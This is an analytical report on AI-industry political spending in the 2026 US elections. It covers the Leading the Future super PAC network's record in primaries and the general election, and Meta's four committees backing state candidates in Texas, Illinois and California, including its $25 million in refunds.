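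Public First spent $600,000 against Evans, and Larsen's super PAC, You Can Push Back, had spent $977,000 for Rutinel in the primary. Leading the Future had enough money to respond. It may have thought Wiener was too strong to beat, or it may have learned from New York that an attack attracts rival donors. Either way, politicians have less reason to fear a threat that the network carries out only once.

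### A late change of position on state laws

While the network fought Bores, it also campaigned against the sort of law he had written. Its nonprofit, Build American AI, opposed state-level regulation and urged Congress to adopt a framework the White House had published in March, Common Dreams reported.

The network's later endorsement of the RAISE Act is compatible with preemption, since a group can accept one state's rules as a national model and still want to stop the other 49 states from writing their own. But the endorsement makes it harder to explain why the network spent $8.1 million opposing Bores, when the best-known objection to him was that he wrote the act.

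The proposed second act would be a harder test for the network, because endorsing the first does not commit it to supporting the second. *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that the new act would give regulators more power to examine how companies develop models, require independent audits and potentially limit the computing resources that AI companies use.

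### The general election

Leading the Future was much less active in the autumn. It had spent $7.4 million on general-election races by October 26, Bot Mutiny reported, and about $10 million by the end of the campaign, mostly in safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to competitive general-election races.

Sledge thinks this is because the industry had noticed how unpopular it was. Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen says the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Sledge may be right, but a group that backs likely winners will end up in safe seats whatever the public thinks of AI. The group finished with just over $20 million in the bank, which is better evidence for Sledge's view. It would probably have spent more if it had expected its help to be welcome in close races.

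Leading the Future made one large bet, on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million on her, Stan reports. One was Building the Future, the committee for candidates who favour data centres. Graham lost to her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

Other counts of the spending on Graham are lower. White counts nearly $4.1 million, including the primary runoff, and Gage found $3.2 million in Transformer's tracker on November 6. If all $4.8 million went to the general election, Graham received nearly half of the network's spending at that stage, and the claim that it spent "mostly in safe seats" would fit the number of races better than the dollars.

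The network had two other notable losses. American Mission spent $590,428 on Aaron Flint, a Republican running for the House in Montana. The network also spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win a Republican primary in North Carolina, but she lost in November to the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis.

### Win rates and money

White separates the races that a group could hardly lose from the ones it might have influenced. Her *Election results* counts a race as competitive if forecasters rate it "Toss-up" or "Lean", and treats races rated "Likely" or "Solid" separately. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) applies this method to the crypto network Fairshake, which advertised a success rate of about 92 percent. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

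Her combined totals for crypto and AI look even worse. By the morning after the election, the industries' side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a result, and only about 27 percent of the money in those races had backed winners. But these totals are a poor guide to Leading the Future's record, because $64 million of the losing money was crypto spending on one Senate race in Ohio. The same comparison for the network alone uses White's figures for Buckhout and Stan's for Graham, Flint and Bores.

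| Measure | Successful | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Backed candidates in primaries decided by July | 25 of 26 | 96% |
| Graham, Flint and Buckhout in November | 0 of 3 | 0% |
| Money spent on those three | $0 of $5.9 million | 0% |
| The same money plus the campaign against Bores | $8.1 million of $14 million | 58% |

As the last row shows, more than half of the money spent in these four contests achieved its immediate aim if Bores's defeat counts as a success, but none did if it doesn't, either because he would have lost anyway or because Lasher wants similar laws. The table leaves out other contested primaries, some of which the network won. The $509,000 spent on Buckhout also achieved its aim at the time, since she won her primary.

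Gage states that the network lost every competitive general-election race it entered, and she counts the same three races. She also lists one win outside the safe seats, by Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat in Florida. Counting that race as competitive would make the record one win in four, which is still a tiny sample.

Graham, Flint and Buckhout were also Republicans running in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Public First, which is on the other side of the AI debate, had similar results. Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost. A candidate's party therefore predicted the result better than the AI donors' views did. The losses show that a few million dollars could not save Republicans in a Democratic wave, but not that AI money repels voters.

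### Campaigning against AI money

Some candidates and activists tried to turn voters against candidates backed by Leading the Future. The boycott campaign QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* asked politicians to pledge to refuse the super PAC's support, and more than 50 grassroots organisations joined. A super PAC can legally spend on a candidate who doesn't want its help, so such a pledge works mainly by making the support embarrassing.

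Leading the Future helped Buckhout in her primary. In the general election, the Guardrails Alliance, the pro-regulation super PAC that some OpenAI employees fund, spent $612,000 against her, more than Leading the Future's network had spent on her. The Guardrails Alliance says its goal is to make AI money "politically toxic".

Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found ads about holding technology companies to account in 136 federal and governors' races, including an ad that attacked Buckhout for her support from AI super PACs. It cites estimates of $60 million in spending on such ads and says that Democrats and their allies ran only two ads mentioning Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies and wants Democrats to keep using this message. Its count is also very broad. One example, from the Nevada governor's race, links the Republican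 Joe Lombardo to Trump's billionaire donors, such as Elon Musk, which has little to do with AI super PACs.

Voters' interest in AI seems to have grown during the year. In June, Rogelberg cited research that ranked AI 29th out of 39 issues in importance. In the NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The surveys asked different questions, and the second included data centres, which people may oppose because of electricity bills or noise. On election day, voters voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

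### The network's own account

In October, a month before the defeats in the November general election, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Politico that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The interview also appeared in Russian as ИноСМИ's *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026). *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026) treats the remark as a confession, which goes too far, because OpenAI says that it never gave to a super PAC. Altman was judging other people's spending, including that of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, whose decision to give no more had become public a few days earlier.

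After the 2026 election, Leading the Future said it was "committed to a multi-cycle effort" and that "2028 will show who actually cares". It has $20 million left, enough for two more campaigns the size of the one against Bores.

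## How Meta's committees spend on state elections

Meta's four committees supported candidates for state office, particularly in states considering rules on AI, data centres or children's use of social media. Meta put $65 million into this effort and took back $25 million before the November 2026 election. Leading the Future, by contrast, spent most of its money on races for Congress.

### Why Meta works in the states

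States, unlike Congress, were passing AI laws. Quartz (2025) reported that 38 states had adopted new ones in 2025 by the time Meta announced the American Technology Excellence Project that September. Tech lobbyists had been good at stopping bills in Washington, where little passes anyway, but Axios warned that they could have a harder time in statehouses, where bills often pass much more easily. California was a particular concern. Democrats had a supermajority in the legislature, and Piedmont Exedra's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) counted more than 50 bills to regulate AI in the session that began in December 2024.

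Meta's interests also go beyond AI. Its spokesperson told Axios that the new committee would defend American technology companies, advocate AI progress, and put parents in charge of how their children use apps and AI. The last aim concerns child-safety law, where Meta wants legislation requiring app stores to verify users' ages and get a parent's approval before a child downloads an app. That would move much of the work to Apple and Google, which run the main app stores. Meta also needs places to build data centres. It owns data centre campuses in Texas, where the leaders of both legislative chambers have made data centres a priority for the 2027 session, according to The Texas Tribune.

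Meta probably chose state races because state legislators were writing the laws it disliked. Campaign finance law is a weaker explanation. Meta notes on its website that corporations may not give to federal candidates, while some states let them give to state candidates. But a company can fund a federal super PAC, so Meta could legally have spent the whole $65 million on congressional races.

### The four committees

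Meta launched its California committee in August 2025 and the American Technology Excellence Project a month later. An older version of Meta's web page on political engagement lists only these two. The current version adds the Forge the Future Project and Making Our Tomorrow, both of which were active by the March 2026 primaries.

| Committee | Where it works | Whom it supports |
|---|---|---|
| American Technology Excellence Project | Nationwide | Candidates of both parties |
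| Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California | California | Xavier Becerra, a Democrat, among others |
| Forge the Future Project | Texas | Republicans |
| Making Our Tomorrow | Illinois | Democrats |

The table lists Texas and Illinois for the two newer committees because local reporting documents their spending there. Neither committee's name refers to a particular state, and they may have worked in others. Their division by party resembles Leading the Future's.

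Brian Baker runs the American Technology Excellence Project with the Democratic firm Hilltop. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had hired him before the 2024 election to improve relations with Republican officials, according to a New York Times report that Quartz cites. When the project launched, Baker called for state legislators who would "champion our tech future" and not let foreign rivals take the lead.

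It is less clear who manages the other three from day to day. Forge the Future's main vendor in Texas was FP1 Strategies, a Virginia consulting firm that may only have carried out someone else's plan. Within Meta, the head of global policy oversees all corporate political activity, and a committee of independent board members oversees the company's policy on political contributions.

### The money and the refunds

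Anastasakos (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*, summarises a New York Times investigation from October 2026 that found the refunds.

| Committee | Received from Meta | Refunded | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Technology Excellence Project | $45 million | $22 million (July and August 2026) | $23 million |
| California committee | $20 million | $3 million (August 2026) | $17 million |
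| Total | $65 million | $25 million | $40 million |

The remainder is what Meta contributed after refunds. It isn't cash on hand, because the committees had already spent part of it.

The two newer committees have no row because the first two account for the full $65 million. Their money probably came out of the $45 million, although reports from Texas and Illinois list Meta as the donor. Adding their receipts to the $65 million could count the same money twice.

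Meta's only public explanation for the refunds came from a spokesperson, who told the Times that they were part of "adjustments" and declined to answer further questions.

Anastasakos describes Meta as "quietly pulling back" and compares Zuckerberg to Greg Brockman. But Meta got back $25 million it had already paid, whereas Brockman never sent his second $25 million to Leading the Future. Brockman also explained his decision.

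Meta may have decided that AI money was becoming a liability for the candidates it wanted to help, or it may have given its committees more than they could use. There is no direct evidence for either explanation. The timing fits the second quite well, since many state legislative seats are safe for one party and the primaries were mostly over by August. The known spending in Texas and Illinois also fits it, at less than $2 million of the $45 million.

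### Texas

Forge the Future began advertising in Texas in February 2026, shortly before the Republican primary. Brandon Waltens of Texas Scorecard, a conservative news site, reviewed the committee's campaign finance reports and found that it had received $1.365 million from Meta that month and spent more than $1.2 million. Nearly all the spending went through FP1 Strategies for digital ads, mail and phone calls.

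The committee spent the most, about $495,000, supporting Kelly Hancock, who was running for comptroller, the state's chief financial officer. It also spent about $194,000 on Trent Ashby, $174,000 on David Cook and $152,000 on Brett Ligon, all candidates for the state Senate. It spent roughly $215,000 in total on eight members of the state House, and no more than $38,000 on any one of them.

Hancock is a slightly odd choice for a company worried about legislation, because a comptroller doesn't vote on bills. But the comptroller's office certifies data centres for a state sales tax exemption, which may explain Meta's interest.

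His ad praised his efforts to keep taxes low, according to a Houston Chronicle article excerpted in The Weaker Party's *Meta launches Texas campaign to get AI-friendly Republicans elected in March primary* (2026). The ad mentioned neither AI nor data centres, and Leading the Future's ads mostly avoided AI too.

The small sums for House incumbents look like an attempt to buy goodwill before the 2027 session. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center told The Texas Tribune that policymakers will probably listen to an industry that spends on elections, and may be afraid to anger it. He was discussing AI money in Congress, but the argument applies at least as well to state legislators, for whom $30,000 of outside help is a lot. Meta has not said publicly which bills it wants Texas to pass or reject.

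### Illinois

Rallies' *Meta Pours $750K into Illinois Primaries Ahead of Social Media Tax Vote* reports that Meta gave $750,000 to Making Our Tomorrow, which by then had spent $340,000 on four Democrats in Illinois House primaries. The committee spent the most on Paul Kendrick, about $142,000. The others were Adam Braun, Aja Kearney and Jaime Andrade, the only incumbent of the four.

The legislature was due to consider taxes on social media companies, a two-year halt to tax incentives for data centres, and limits on the algorithms platforms use for minors. None of these is an AI safety law like New York's RAISE Act. A tax on social media would cost Meta money directly, but most of Leading the Future's donors would have little reason to care about it.

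Andrade lost the Democratic nomination to Miguel Alvelo Rivera, whom United Working Families, a left-wing political organisation in Chicago, congratulated in its *Statement on the 2026 Primary Election Results* (2026). Incumbents usually win their primaries, so this was a real setback for Meta, although one race is little evidence of whether its money helped or hurt.

### California

Meta spent money in California through its own committee and by funding California Leads, a separate group whose other main donor is Google.

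Meta's own committee spent about $1.2 million to support Xavier Becerra, the Democratic nominee for governor of California. That is large by the standards of the Texas and Illinois races but modest for a governor's race in the most populous state. Phoenix Project, an advocacy group that opposes this kind of spending, calls $1 million in such a campaign "a drop in the bucket" in *The Astroturf Network Goes Statewide* and argues that the same money matters much more in local races.

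California Leads spent $17 million on legislative races, backing moderate Democrats against more left-wing ones, according to *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026). That sum includes money from both Meta and Google, though it happens to equal what Meta's own committee kept after its refund. Grow California, a group funded mainly by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen and the venture capitalist Tim Draper, spent another $24 million on similar candidates. The two groups made 30 percent of all independent expenditures in the state's legislative races.

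Wolffe found that almost all of their candidates won, and that at least nine Democrats with business support were on their way to the legislature. One of the winners, Fresno council member Annalisa Perea, had help from a Meta-funded committee, according to The Business Journal, which reprinted the article as *Big Tech spending reshapes California Legislature in 2026 election*.

In Assembly District 67, in Orange and Los Angeles counties, the labour leader Ada Briceño had the state Democratic Party's endorsement and was well ahead of her nearest Democratic rival, Mark Pulido, in internal polls. Between April 9 and the June 2 primary, interest groups spent $9.2 million on attacking Briceño and promoting Pulido. Most of the money came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen. Two local cardrooms spent $500,000 to help Briceño. Pulido got through the primary and won the seat in November.

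Briceño says the money is the only reason Pulido survived the primary. She is not neutral, and internal polls are often too optimistic, but her claim is plausible because few voters know much about Assembly candidates and outside spending favoured Pulido by about 18 to one. Alex Bores, by contrast, had support from rival AI donors.

This kind of spending is more powerful because an individual may give a California legislative candidate no more than $5,900 per election, while outside groups face no such limit. Johnson and Kimelman (2026), in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle*, found that tech interests had supplied at least 20 percent of contributions to outside groups active in legislative races. Total spending on those races had passed $128 million by late October, compared with $74.2 million in 2022. Critics told them that the industry was trying to buy the legislature. The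 industry responds that it advocates for itself like any other interest group. Unions and cardrooms do spend on these races too, though in District 67 the amounts were very unequal.

### Whether the committees attacked anyone

Meta's four committees are not known to have attacked any AI-safety-minded legislator by name, whereas Leading the Future campaigned against Bores. Their known spending in Texas and Illinois supported candidates, as did the $1.2 million for Becerra.

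Of Meta's committees, California Leads comes closest to having paid for attacks on candidates. Some of Meta's money was part of the $9.2 million spent on the Briceño race, which included attacks. Jessie Lopez's campaign (2026) made a similar complaint about another Assembly race, listing $427,844 from California Leads among the money spent to support her opponent or attack her. That is as much as 72 people could give at the legal maximum. But the list doesn't separate support from attacks, and Lopez has an obvious interest in the matter. The list also includes a larger sum, $765,535, from Grow California.

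Neither woman was known mainly for AI legislation. Briceño's background is in the labour movement, and the tech groups generally opposed candidates whom unions supported. Business interests had many reasons to prefer Pulido that were unrelated to AI safety.

Money that promotes a rival can end a politician's career as effectively as an attack ad, but it is less useful as a warning to other politicians because they can't tell which bill prompted it. Meta seems to have been more interested in having friendly legislators than in punishing anyone as a warning to others.

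### Compared with Leading the Future

Meta is the only reported donor to its four committees, so it can change their budget alone, as it did in the summer of 2026. Leading the Future depends on a few wealthy people, so when Brockman stopped giving, it still had the others' money. The network can campaign only on causes its donors share, while Meta can use its committees for any issue that affects the company, including social media taxes and app store rules.

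Leading the Future wants Congress to override state AI laws, while Meta tries to influence the state laws themselves. The two approaches are compatible, but Meta's doesn't depend on Congress passing a law. Federal preemption of AI laws also would not address many of Meta's concerns in the states, such as a tax on social media or a local decision about a data centre.

Meta is more open about whose money it is spending. It lists all four committees on its website and publishes reports of its corporate contributions. The name of its California committee contains the company's initials, and the Texas one appears in state filings as "Forge the Future Project with Meta". But OpenAI describes the Brockmans' gifts to Leading the Future as personal. Andreessen and Horowitz are in between, because they gave through their firm.

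This openness has limits. The Hancock ad in Texas described his record on taxes and didn't mention data centres. Meta also says it makes no campaign contribution "with the expectation that Meta will receive something in return". That may be true in the narrow sense that it doesn't trade money for votes on particular bills, but Meta created these committees to elect legislators who would support its policies, and clearly hoped to benefit.
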